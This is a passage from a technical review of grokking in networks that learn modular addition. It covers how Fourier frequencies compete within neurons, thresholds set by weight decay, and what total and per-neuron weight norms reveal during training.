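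Their derivation also indicates which activation functions can work. For any fixed a, every answer is equally common, so the part of the gradient that comes from the activation's slope at zero averages out, leaving a part that depends on its curvature there. Tanh has a slope at zero but no curvature, and networks with tanh generalized very poorly in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Networks with a linear activation could hardly fit the training set. Squared activation and ReLU both generalized well with suitable weight decay. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the expansion doesn't strictly apply to it, but its |x|/2 part plays a similar role.

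### One winner per neuron

The frequencies grow independently, so they compete only as in a race, and the form of the growth law makes that race lopsided. For an aligned wave with α = √2β, the equations reduce to β′ = 2pβ², so 1/β falls at the constant rate 2p.

Compare this with ordinary exponential growth. If two quantities both grow by 10% per step, the larger one keeps its lead but never extends it in relative terms. Under β′ = 2pβ², the growth rate itself rises with size. With p = 23, take two aligned waves that start at 0.020 and 0.018. After one unit of time they have reached 0.25 and 0.10, and after 1.05 units 0.59 and 0.14. A lead of 11% has become a factor of more than four. (On paper the first wave becomes infinite at time 1.09. In a real network the logits stop being small before then, and the equations no longer apply.)

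He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which a frequency's ticket is its starting amplitude and misalignment. Their theorem covers a special case where every frequency in the neuron starts with the same amplitude and only the phases are random. The ranking of frequencies is then settled at the start, because a frequency that is better aligned than another and at least as large stays ahead of it. The frequency with the smallest starting misalignment dominates within a time of order log p/(pκ), where κ is the starting amplitude, with a probability that approaches one as p grows.

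The evidence that a larger starting amplitude gives a wave an advantage comes from simulation. He et al. varied a wave's initial amplitude and misalignment, trained for 10,000 steps each time, and found that waves that started larger or better aligned ended with larger amplitudes.

The theorem holds starting amplitude fixed, but in practice amplitude may well matter more than phase alignment, and it probably decides which frequency wins in most neurons. With random phases and 56 frequencies (p = 113), the best-aligned frequency starts about 3° from perfect alignment on average, and the runner-up about 6°. The cosines of these angles are 0.998 and 0.994, so the two grow at almost the same rate. The amplitudes in random Gaussian weights, however, vary between frequencies by about half their mean.

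The lottery explains two features of the trained network with p = 23. Each of the 11 frequencies is equally likely to win in any neuron, so all 11 should appear among the 512 neurons in roughly equal numbers. He and colleagues did find all 11, and they treat an exactly equal split as an approximation. They also proved that because the winning wave's starting phase is independent of its misalignment, the phases stay evenly spread as they turn. This gives each cluster the even spread of phases that the network needs to cancel its errors. However, a separate lottery in each neuron should produce every frequency, so it can't explain a transformer that uses only five.

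The growth law also applies between neurons. With squared activation, a neuron whose best wave starts slightly larger or better aligned outgrows the other neurons, just as that wave outgrows the neuron's other frequencies. He and colleagues attribute the imbalance they saw with squared activation to this effect, and they suggest normalizing the gradient steps as a remedy.

For a ReLU neuron with a single wave, their formulas make α grow in proportion to β, and β in proportion to α. Both therefore grow exponentially, and aligned neurons keep their relative sizes. This would help explain why their ReLU network ended up with nearly equal neuron norms, though they don't draw this conclusion. The explosive race between frequencies depends on the squared activation, so it does not carry over directly to the networks in most experiments.

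For ReLU, He and colleagues did prove that a neuron with one pure wave mostly keeps it. The gradient also pushes some weight into multiples of the wave's frequency, and this push shrinks roughly with the inverse square of the multiple. In the incoming weights, the push reaches only odd multiples. A square wave is made up of these frequencies, so the push is a plausible origin of the near-square waves that Swaroop found in ReLU networks.

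### Weight decay sets a threshold

These equations don't make any frequency disappear. The non-dominant frequencies only grow more slowly, or shrink for a while and recover. Adding weight decay can make them disappear.

Wang and colleagues keep separate incoming lists for the two numbers, so each frequency has three amplitudes. When the phases are aligned, each amplitude grows at a rate C times the product of the other two and shrinks at a rate λ times itself. C is a constant that depends on the activation function and the data. If all three amplitudes are equal, the system reduces to one equation:

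a′ = Ca² − λa = a(Ca − λ).

The amplitude a grows if it is above λ/C and shrinks if it is below, because growth scales with a² and decay scales with a.

As an example, take C = 1 and λ = 0.1, so that the threshold is 0.1. Neuron A starts with amplitudes of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 at three frequencies, and neuron B with 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05. The equation has the exact solution 1/a(t) = C/λ + (1/a(0) − C/λ)e^(λt), which gives these values at time 6:

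| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amplitudes | 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 |
| Amplitudes at time 6 | 1.12, 0.25, 0.035 | 0.069, 0.045, 0.035 |
| Neuron norm, relative to start | 4.5 | 0.80 |
| Frequency concentration at start | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Frequency concentration at time 6 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

In neuron A, the largest wave comes to dominate while the smallest fades. The neuron's norm doesn't reveal this pruning within the neuron, because the norm rises 4.5-fold. In neuron B, no wave exceeds the threshold, so all of them shrink and the whole neuron fades. The same rule, applied to each frequency separately, produces both kinds of pruning. Neuron B's concentration rises slightly as it fades, because its smaller waves shrink faster, so rising concentration alone doesn't show that a neuron is becoming useful.

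The wave that starts at 0.15 in neuron A is above the threshold, so under this equation it would keep growing and become infinite at about time 11. Wang and colleagues prove only that the leading frequency becomes infinite first, and that its share of the neuron's weight tends to one as it does. Real amplitudes stay finite, so something else has to make the smaller wave fade. A plausible cause, which their proof doesn't cover, is that C falls as the network fits its data and the gradients weaken. If C dropped to 0.3 at time 6, the threshold would rise to 0.33. The smaller wave, then at 0.25, would start to shrink, while the leading one, at 1.12, would keep growing.

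The proof itself uses a neat change of variables. Wang and colleagues factor the shrinkage e^(−λt) out of all the weights and replace ordinary time t with a rescaled time

s = (C/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

In these variables, the weights follow the equations without decay, but s never exceeds C/λ, however long training lasts. Decay in effect gives every frequency a fixed amount of time, measured by s, and a frequency grows rapidly only if it would do so within that time without decay.

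This version also covers waves that start out of phase, which lose amplitude while their phases align. Solving the equations for three equal amplitudes gives a threshold starting amplitude of about 1.2λ/C for a wave that starts 90° out of phase, and about 2λ/C for one that starts 150° out. With λ/C = 0.1, a wave of amplitude 0.15 would survive if it started 90° out but not 150° out. Decay can therefore eliminate a wave that would only have been delayed by its starting phase without decay.

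Random training labels also raise the threshold. In Wang and colleagues' estimate, the growth term shrinks by the share of labels that are random. Randomizing half the labels would therefore halve C and double the amplitude a frequency needs to survive.

### How well the equations match real training

Wang and colleagues ran two checks. They first compared the simplified gradient with the actual one and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Computing the simplified gradient from the full, clean addition table instead of the actual training set made little difference. A similarity of 0.9 still leaves an angle of about 26° between the two gradients, and small errors in direction can add up over thousands of steps.

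The second check covered whole training runs. Wang and colleagues trained a GELU network with 50 neurons on the full table for p = 7, and ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency. In 93% of those, the equations gave the same dominant frequency as the real network. Guessing would give 33%, since there are only three frequencies when p = 7. This is good evidence that the starting weights determine the dominant frequency in roughly the way the theory describes, but it comes from about 25 neurons in a very small network.

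This run provides little evidence about the decay threshold because its neurons typically started far above it. With the run's weight decay of 0.0001 and the paper's formula for the growth constant, the threshold is near 0.002. Typical starting amplitudes were around 0.1, about 60 times larger, so decay is also unlikely to explain why the other half of the neurons never settled.

The evidence for the threshold is less direct. In Wang and colleagues' larger networks with p = 113, excessive decay drove all the weights to zero, as one would expect if no frequency in any neuron could exceed the threshold. Those runs used Adam instead of plain gradient descent, so λ/C can't be taken as a numerical prediction for them.

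All of this theory needs small weights, which is a tight restriction. For a winning wave to become ten times larger than an aligned runner-up, it has to grow at least tenfold. With 512 neurons, each carrying a single wave, He and colleagues' bound on the differences between logits reaches 1 when the amplitudes are about 0.06. The amplitudes would therefore have to start below about 0.006 for the winner to gain that tenfold lead before the bound reaches 1. He and colleagues' results on actual training, rather than the idealized equations, cover only the stage in which weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. That stage is long enough for the phases to align but may be too short for one frequency to take over.

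Training on only part of the table introduces another error. Wang and colleagues, who trained their larger networks on 80% of the table, estimated this error. It averages to zero over random choices of the training set, and their bound on its size shrinks as p grows. But for an activation with a nonzero slope at zero, such as GELU, part of that bound is proportional to the size of the weights, while the growth term is proportional to the square of that size. Starting from smaller weights therefore doesn't necessarily make the theory more accurate when the table is incomplete.

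### Other explanations of the same pattern

An older line of theory describes the optimal network without modeling how training reaches it. The margin of a network on one input is the logit of the right answer minus the highest wrong logit. Morwani and colleagues (2023) showed that when a network's smallest margin is as large as possible for a given size of weights, its neurons use Fourier features. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the result from two addends to any number of addends. In the optimal network, every neuron carries one frequency with aligned phases, and every frequency appears in some neuron. They also trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers mod 47. Its neurons were nearly pure waves, spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies.

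The two approaches are related. He et al. showed that while the weights are small, reducing the usual loss is the same as increasing the average margin. The margin theory explains why pure waves are a good solution for training to reach, but it can't predict which frequency will come to dominate a given neuron, or when.

It also uses an unusual measure of weight size, which for two inputs is the sum of the cubes of the neuron norms. Ordinary weight decay uses the sum of the squares. With squared activation, a neuron's contribution to the logits scales with the cube of its norm, so one neuron of norm 2 can contribute as much as eight neurons of norm 1. The sum of cubes is 8 in both cases, but the sum of squares is 4 for the single neuron and 8 for the eight. Ordinary weight decay therefore favors a few large neurons when the activation is squared, as long as enough of them remain to cancel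 one another's errors. With ReLU, the contribution scales with the square of the norm, so weight decay does not favor fewer, larger neurons. This fits Swaroop's observation that nearly half of the neurons faded out with squared activation and none did with ReLU.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, instead describe training as a series of plateaus. Most neurons stay dormant near zero while the active ones reduce the loss as far as they can. Then a group of dormant neurons becomes active, and the network learns a new frequency. When they trained a network with squared activation on addition mod 20, it learned its frequencies one at a time, with neurons grouped by frequency and their phases spread out.

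The staggered timing may come from their inputs, which encode each number as a shifted copy of a template made of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The three frequencies are therefore unequal from the start. The usual one-hot code contains all frequencies in equal strength, so only the random starting weights can put one ahead of another. If stepwise growth also occurs with one-hot inputs, neuron norms should rise in batches, one frequency cluster after another. In the equations of He and colleagues, all frequencies instead grow in parallel from the first step.

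Neither account explains why Nanda and colleagues' transformers kept only a handful of key frequencies. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied how frequencies compete in a shared embedding, where each frequency arranges the numbers on a circle and only a few circles survive training. Over many random starts, frequencies with a larger initial signal or gradient survived more often. These advantages resemble He and colleagues' lottery tickets, but the frequencies compete once across the whole network instead of separately in each neuron. This supports, but doesn't directly test, the idea that the shared embedding limits the number of frequencies and the task does not.

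Tian (2024) attributes single-frequency neurons to the loss itself. According to He and colleagues' summary, Tian used a modified squared loss, which splits into separate terms for each frequency. In a very wide network, training drives certain sums over all the neurons toward zero. These sums multiply amplitudes at different frequencies, so they are zero if every neuron carries only one frequency. On this view, mixed neurons disappear because mixing causes errors, not because one frequency grew faster than the others. But positive and negative contributions from different neurons can also cancel, so a sum of zero doesn't prove that each neuron has only one frequency.

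In later work, Tian (2025) divides grokking into three stages. In the first, the hidden features barely change. In the second, neurons learn features independently of one another, and in the third, the features interact. The equations in He et al. describe independent learning like that in the second stage. He et al. also see a resemblance between Tian's stages and the three phases of their own grokking experiment, which used 75% of the table for p = 23. There, memorization ended at about step 2,200. Most of the neurons they displayed already had a leading frequency by then, along with noise at the others, and weight decay then removed the noise. They observed this cleanup in the experiment, but none of their theorems covers it. By step 2,200 the network gives confident answers, so its probabilities are far from uniform, and each neuron's gradient depends on what all the others have learned.

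## What the total weight norm shows during training

The theory covers little beyond the end of memorization, so researchers have relied on measurements for the later stages. They have most often plotted the total weight norm, which is easy to compute for any network. In modular addition, its trend often changes at about the time the network generalizes.

### Three phases in one transformer

Nanda and colleagues knew which five key frequencies their finished transformer used, so they could measure how much the network depended on them throughout training. They repeated a deletion test like the one they had run on the finished network, removing the key frequencies from the logits and keeping everything else. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after this removal. Removing five frequencies does little harm to a network that memorizes, because memorized answers should be spread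 over all frequencies, but a network that computes with those five fails without them.

During memorization, up to epoch 1,400 (each epoch is one training step), the training loss and the excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting its data without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the training loss stays low while the excluded loss rises, so the network still gets the training pairs right but relies more and more on the key frequencies. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly in this phase, while the test loss stays high. The test loss drops only during cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, when the sum of squared weights falls steeply. The Gini coefficients of the embedding and of the neuron-to-output matrix W_L jump at the same time, so the weight in both matrices is concentrating at fewer frequencies.

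Training runs with four other seeds went through the same phases. All four finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs.

Nanda and colleagues attribute both declines in the sum to weight decay. The wave solution needs less weight than the memorized answers, so once it works, decay tends to remove the rest. Their runs with other moduli fit this explanation. With p = 53, 30% of the table is only 843 pairs, which take little weight to memorize, and the networks never generalized at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. With p = 401, 30% is about 48,000 pairs, and the networks generalized immediately. With p = 113 and no weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, so the wave solution apparently never began to form.

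During circuit formation, the total weight norm declines smoothly while weight decay and the gradient make large, mostly offsetting changes to the weights. Decay removes 0.1% of every weight per step in this run, so over 8,000 steps it would shrink a weight that received no gradient by a factor of about 3,000. The network fitted its training pairs the whole time, so its weights as a whole can't have shrunk anywhere near that much. The gradient must have been replacing nearly everything that decay removed. The curve shows only the small net loss, and it doesn't show which weights the gradient rebuilt and which decayed.

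### The norm as an explanation

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that the norm explains grokking. They trained networks at different fixed total norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the training and test loss at each norm. The training loss is L-shaped when plotted against the norm, because it is high when the weights are too small to fit the data and close to zero at every larger norm. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum near a critical norm w_c. Above w_c, a network can fit its training data and still generalize badly.

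On this account, a network that starts above w_c first moves to a nearby solution that fits the training data. The gradient there is almost zero, so only weight decay still moves the weights. If the norm starts at w₀ and decay at rate λ is the only force, the norm shrinks as w₀e^(−λt) and reaches w_c after a time

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/λ.

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in small networks that learned to imitate another network and started with weights twice the usual size. The number of steps needed to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, while the number of steps needed to generalize was inversely proportional to it.

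Larger starting weights also produced grokking on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arithmetic networks grok even from ordinary starting weights, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the embedding. While the embedding is random, the rest of the network has to store on the order of p² answers, which requires large weights, but once the embedding is orderly, it only has to distinguish about p cases. The norm therefore climbs well above its starting value during overfitting and drops below it when the network generalizes. Constraining the norm to a small value almost eliminated the delay before generalization.

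*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) provides data for a further check of the formula. It reports how long networks took to grok addition while learning multiplication at the same time, averaged over three seeds:

| Weight decay | Steps to grok addition | Decay × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
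| 0 | never | |

For weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5, the product of decay and delay is nearly constant, as the formula predicts. But the product is too large for decay to be the only force acting on the norm. These runs used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, so with a product of 9,000, decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,000 (assuming PyTorch's version of AdamW). No working network shrinks that much. The delay scales with decay as predicted, but the norm doesn't fall to a critical value through decay alone. The gradient opposes decay throughout, as in Nanda and colleagues' run.

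Too much weight decay can also prevent grokking. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), networks of about 12,000 weights trained on addition mod 10 grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% at a decay of 0.1 and none at 1.0.

### Similar norms at the moment of grokking

If there is a critical norm, similar networks should generalize at similar norms. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) logged the norm in six networks trained on addition mod 97, with one seed each. They used the root-mean-square norm, which is the total norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. Five of the networks had width 512, including three with four hidden layers and two transformers. Their norms started between 0.12 and 0.21 and were between 0.016 and 0.025 when the networks grokked.

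A ReLU network and a GELU network grokked at almost the same norm, 0.0219 and 0.0225, although the ReLU network's delay was 6.9 times as long. Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function affects how fast the norm falls but not the norm at which the network generalizes. But the two runs also had different weight decay. With the ReLU network's weight decay, a GELU network grokked at 0.0236, and the delays differed by only a factor of 3.3.

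The agreement among the five networks depends partly on dividing by network size. Judging by their layer sizes, the four-layer networks have about 1.15 million weights and the transformers about 3.25 million. Without the division, the total norms are 24 to 25 for the four-layer networks, and 29 and 46 for the transformers. Manir and Rupa's sixth network, with two hidden layers of width 256, has a total norm of about 30, though it looks like an outlier after the division, at 0.0695. It isn't obvious which version of the norm should be critical. The norm curves also flatten toward the end, so anything that happens late in a run will happen at about the same norm, whether or not the norm causes it.

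*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* gives firmer evidence, with 12 to 16 seeds per setting. Its main network has a learned embedding and one hidden layer of 256 GELU neurons. The norm peaks during memorization, then falls until the network generalizes. With p = 59 and a weight decay of 1, the norm at generalization was 56.4 for networks trained on 30% of the addition table and 55.7 for networks trained on 65%. It varied by 1 to 2% across training fractions. At a weight decay of 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold but changed the norm at grokking by less than 1%.

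The critical norm fell as weight decay increased, from about 63 at a decay of 0.3 to 55 at 1 and 49 at 3. It rose from 42 to 67 as p increased from 29 to 97. The dependence on decay makes it hard to see the critical norm as a fixed threshold that networks must reach, since if a network can generalize at 63, the task doesn't require another network's norm to fall to 49 first.

### Holding the norm fixed

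To test whether the norm matters causally, the researchers let networks memorize and then held the total norm at a chosen multiple ρ of its critical value. They did this by multiplying all the weights by a common factor after every step. The networks in each comparison had the same starting weights and training data. With p = 59 and 40% of the table, the median number of steps to grok was:

| Held norm ÷ critical norm | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
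|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every one of these norms, so grokking does not require a particular value, but the delay grew steeply with the norm. In a finer sweep at the lower learning rate, the delay was proportional to e^(7.6ρ) for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, so a 10% higher norm roughly doubles the delay. The exponent was about the same for four moduli from 41 to 71, though nobody has derived it from theory. At ρ = 1.30 the delay was about 30% shorter than the exponential predicts. No seed grokked within 20,000 steps at that norm and a learning rate of 0.001, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that a high norm prevents generalization. Networks for p = 31 held at ρ = 0.85 memorized but did not grok within the step budget, which suggests that the solution needs some minimum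 norm.

Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely altered the delay by only about 15%, because the norm soon drifted back. Rescaling itself doesn't cause the delay, since networks held at ρ = 1 grokked at roughly the usual time.

Holding the norm higher makes each update smaller relative to the weights, but this doesn't seem enough to explain the longer delay. Raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.30 reduces the relative update size by only about a third, while the delay grows 19-fold at the lower learning rate. Raising the learning rate to make updates eight times larger shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

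It is less clear whether the experiment separates the effect of the norm from that of weight decay. The researchers accept that holding the norm low has the same effect as stronger decay, but argue that the delays at high norms differ because no decay setting produces those norms in free training. However, their comparison covers decays from 1 to 8, and in their measurements a decay of 0.3 led to grokking at a norm of about 63, the same as at ρ = 1.15.

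The clamp also cancels decoupled weight decay, because decay multiplies every weight by the same factor and the rescaling immediately undoes this. Each gradient step still lengthens the weight vector, and the rescaling then shrinks all the weights by a common factor to restore its length. Weights that the gradient keeps rebuilding hold steady or grow, while the others fade, so the makeup of the norm can change completely even though the total stays constant. Grokking at a fixed norm is therefore unsurprising if it depends on which weights survive. The researchers tracked each layer's share of the norm, which drifted by up to 6 percentage points, about as much as in training without the clamp. Those shares don't show how the weight moved between neurons within a layer.

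### Layer normalization, attention and sparse parity

The same researchers repeated the measurements on a one-layer transformer with layer normalization (LayerNorm), which rescales a network's internal vectors to a standard size, so doubling the weights that feed into it has almost no effect on its output. The total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% across training fractions. Only the norm of the unembedding, which comes after the last normalization and sets the size of the logits, stayed within 3 to 5%. Holding any one group of weights at a higher norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two. Manir and Rupa's two transformers also use layer normalization, so their total norms may not mean much.

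When the researchers removed layer normalization, the effect of the total norm returned, stronger than before. The median time to grok rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15. A 10% higher norm multiplied this time by almost five.

They also tried sparse parity, where the network must determine whether a few relevant bits hidden in a longer string contain an odd number of ones. This task has no natural solution in waves. The norm at grokking again depended on weight decay and hardly at all on the learning rate, but it also changed with the amount of training data. Networks held at a high norm behaved just like networks with weak decay. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that parity has many solutions spread over a range of norms, whereas modular addition has essentially one, tied to a particular scale.

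### Generalization while the norm rises

In all these cases, free training lowered the norm before the network generalized. It doesn't always. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a ReLU network on 40% of the table for addition mod 97. In place of weight decay they penalized either the sum of the absolute values of the weights (an ℓ1 penalty) or the sum of each matrix's singular values. The networks still grokked, and weaker penalties led to longer delays. With the ℓ1 penalty, the total norm rose while the network generalized. (An ℓ1 penalty never produced grokking in Nanda and colleagues' transformers, but they tried only three strengths, from 1 to 100.)

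In this case, the ℓ1 penalty pushes down the sum of absolute weights. If that sum falls while the sum of squares rises, the participation ratio of the individual weights, which is the square of the first sum divided by n times the second, must fall. A few weights must then be growing while many others shrink. The total norm alone would show the growth, and a reader could easily miss the pruning.

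In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained student transformers without weight decay on addition and subtraction mod 107. The students learned partly from the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked the same operation mod 113. Their norms rose and they generalized, so Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking. When they trained networks from scratch without weight decay, on 30% of the table, none grokked within 15,000 steps. The student results show that a network with a rising norm can generalize, but they are weak evidence about how networks discover the solution on their own.

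Outside arithmetic, Golechha (2024) found grokking with rising norms and no weight decay on MNIST and on film reviews, according to the summary in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, saw the same on 1,000 MNIST images and kept training. Test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and then collapsed to around 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The norm rose throughout, both while the network was learning to generalize and while it was losing that ability. With a small weight decay, test accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

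*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* responds to such cases by arguing that the norm determines how long grokking takes, not whether it is possible. The clamp experiment supports this for high norms in modular addition, because every network held at or above the critical norm grokked when given enough steps. A network without weight decay that fails to generalize in 15,000 or 40,000 steps may therefore only be slow. Power and colleagues' original network, trained without weight decay, needed close to a million steps.

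The reply has limits, though, because the clamp covered norms only up to 30% above the critical value and so provides little evidence about networks whose norms keep growing. In a network trained with weight decay, He and colleagues even saw the norm rise during generalization. In Notsawo and colleagues' experiments, the strength of a different penalty controlled the delay. Their theorem gives a delay proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength) for a broad class of penalties, provided that the penalty favors a solution that generalizes. This suggests that the delay depends on how quickly training removes what the network doesn't need. The total norm often tracks that process well under weight decay, but it can be misleading under other penalties.

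### What a single total leaves out

During cleanup, some frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformer lost a larger share of their weight than others. The falling total alone can't establish this, because it would also fall if every weight shrank by the same fraction. The evidence is a jump in the Gini coefficient, which uniform shrinking would leave unchanged. Nanda and colleagues also tracked the size of each key frequency's wave in the logits. All five waves grew over training, even as the sum of squared weights fell.

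Networks with similar total norms can also differ in how much of their weight is concentrated at a few frequencies. Manir and Rupa's transformer with the strongest weight decay and their fastest four-layer network grokked at total norms of roughly 29 and 24. After grokking, five frequencies held 98.5% of the squared weight in the transformer's embedding, compared with 74.7% in the four-layer network's. A rising total norm is also ambiguous. In Prakash and Martin's collapsed network, a few weights had become extremely large in magnitude, including one of about −14.8, while most weights in the same layer stayed near zero.

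Even together, the total norm and the Gini coefficient don't show whether pruning happened within neurons or between them. The total norm falls and the Gini coefficient rises if every neuron loses its minor waves, or if the neurons serving the key frequencies stay the same and all the others fade. Networks with the same total norm can also spread it very differently among their neurons. To distinguish such cases, we need to record each neuron's norm throughout training.

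## What tracking each neuron's norm adds

Wang and colleagues recorded the norm and frequency concentration of every neuron during training. Plotting one against the other separates the two kinds of pruning. A neuron that loses its minor frequencies moves up the concentration axis, while one that drops out moves toward zero on the norm axis. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) had already tracked individual neurons in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, but on a different task.

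### Most neurons shrink and a few grow

The network has 2,000 GELU neurons and learns addition mod 113 from 80% of the table, about 10,200 pairs. A tenth of these pairs have random labels.

At the start, all the neurons sit close together on the plot. Each has 339 weights, drawn at random with a variance of 1/2,000, so its norm is about 0.41 and varies by only about 4% between neurons. In each of a neuron's three lists, the strongest of the 56 frequencies accounts for about 8% of the squared weight on average.

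Wang and colleagues plotted the neurons at epochs 10, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Over that time, most neurons' norms shrank steadily toward zero. A few neurons' norms grew, and these neurons all had fairly high frequency concentration. A ReLU network with the same set-up behaved similarly. The pattern also fits the finished networks that Swaroop examined, where neurons without a clear frequency had smaller outgoing norms.

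The relation holds in only one direction, since a neuron whose norm is shrinking can also become more concentrated. A count of highly concentrated neurons could therefore include some that barely affect the output.

The growth equations behind the decay threshold suggest why larger neurons tend to be more concentrated. When a neuron's phases are aligned, a wave of amplitude a adds to the neuron's squared norm at a rate proportional to a³, while decay removes squared norm at a rate proportional to a². If two neurons have the same norm, but one has a single wave and the other has 56 equal waves, each of the 56 waves is smaller than the single wave by a factor of √56, or about 7.5. Decay removes the same amount from both neurons, but the concentrated neuron gains squared norm about 7.5 times as fast, so its growth is more likely to exceed decay. These equations assume small weights, so they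 explain the early split between neurons better than their final sizes.

### What makes a neuron grow

To see what causes the growth, Wang and colleagues used their split of norm growth into drive and decay to compare the 100 most concentrated neurons with the 100 least concentrated. The drive measures how much enlarging a neuron would reduce the loss. If all of the neuron's weights grow by 1%, the loss falls by about 1% of the drive.

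Norm growth was largely confined to the concentrated group and happened as the network's accuracy improved. The size of the gap between the groups is harder to interpret. Larger neurons tend to have both more drive and more decay, so a group that has already grown will have more of each. Dividing a neuron's drive by its squared norm would give a fairer comparison, because under the idealized equation a neuron grows exactly when this ratio exceeds λ.

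The loss is an average over training pairs, so the drive also splits exactly into a part from correctly labeled pairs and a part from randomly labeled ones. In the concentrated neurons, nearly all of the drive came from the correctly labeled pairs. The randomly labeled pairs supplied almost none, compared with the 10% they would have supplied if every pair contributed equally.

The wave solution explains this, because an aligned neuron's useful wave always peaks at the correct sum. Random labels fall on the high and low parts of the wave about equally often, so their effects on the neuron's size largely cancel.

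The result also matches the network's behavior at a weight decay of 0.0005, where it generalized without learning the random labels. At 0.0001 it generalized but also learned almost all of the random labels, so some of its weights must store individual answers. Applying the same split to that run could show whether these weights belong to the less concentrated neurons.

Random labels have more influence at the start of training. During the first 100 epochs, the loss on randomly labeled pairs fell faster than the loss on correctly labeled ones, whatever share of the labels was random. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pairs that share both an input number and a label, because such pairs strengthen the same weights. Two different correctly labeled pairs with the same first number, such as 3 + 5 and 3 + 6, never share a label, but a random label can match another pair's label by chance.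 On a full table with a tenth of the labels random, a randomly labeled pair shares an input number and a label with about 2 other pairs on average, compared with about 0.2 for a correctly labeled pair. Growth in a neuron's norm during these first epochs is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is forming a useful wave.

### When neurons drop out

Sager and colleagues tracked the number of neurons in use during training. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and learns addition mod 31 from 60% of the table, or about 577 pairs, using Adam with coupled weight decay. In five runs, they recorded the participation ratio of the first layer's outgoing norms every 50 epochs.

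The number of effective neurons falls during the grokking delay, after the networks memorize their training sets and before they generalize. All five networks had fitted their training sets by epoch 100, when the ratio of effective to total neurons was still at least 0.997. Random starting weights give about 0.998, so memorization hardly changed how evenly the weight was spread. When test accuracy first reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, the ratio had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67, or 151 to 172 effective neurons out of 256. It changed by at most 0.05 from then to epoch 20,000, and in separate runs of 200,000 epochs it ended at about 0.60.

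Most of this decline comes from about 84 of the 256 neurons, whose outgoing norms are below a tenth of the layer's mean by the end of training. The participation ratio among the other 172 is 0.89, equivalent to 153 equally strong neurons. So the 84 weak neurons explain about four fifths of the fall from 255 to roughly 154, and unequal norms among the other 172 explain the rest.

Outgoing norms probably overstate how many neurons matter to the output. When Sager and colleagues multiplied each outgoing norm by the neuron's average activation, the ratio in finished networks was 0.34, or about 88 neurons. When they instead measured how deleting each neuron affected the correct answer's logit, it was 0.42, or about 108. The time course covers only the plain outgoing norms, so the number of neurons that matter to the output may have fallen on a different schedule. Neurons that drop out lose their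 outgoing weights first, so a norm that includes incoming weights, like Wang and colleagues', may show the loss later.

The two studies seem to disagree about how many neurons disappear: most of them in Wang and colleagues' network, but only about a third in Sager and colleagues'. Layer width may explain much of the difference. When Sager and colleagues varied the width of their layers, the effective count rose far more slowly than the number of neurons:

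| Neurons in the layer | Effective neuron count | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 94% |
| 128 | 101 | 79% |
| 512 | 205 | 40% |
| 2,048 | 332 | 16% |

A layer of 2,000 neurons should therefore lose most of them. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues used a larger modulus, one hidden layer and a different activation function.

Both studies used Adam with coupled decay, which shrinks weights fastest when they receive little gradient. Sager and colleagues used AdamW with a decay of 1, and their network still had a participation ratio of 0.91 after 80,000 epochs. Swaroop also used AdamW, and only about 9% of the ReLU neurons ended up without a clear frequency. Wang and colleagues could generally reproduce their results with AdamW, but they show only accuracy and loss curves for it, and similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a similar spread of norms. A network can generalize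 while keeping most of its neurons, and in that case the pruning has to happen within neurons.

### Pruning inside neurons while norms rise

He and colleagues observed this kind of pruning in a network with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 75% of the table for p = 23 with AdamW and a weight decay of 2.

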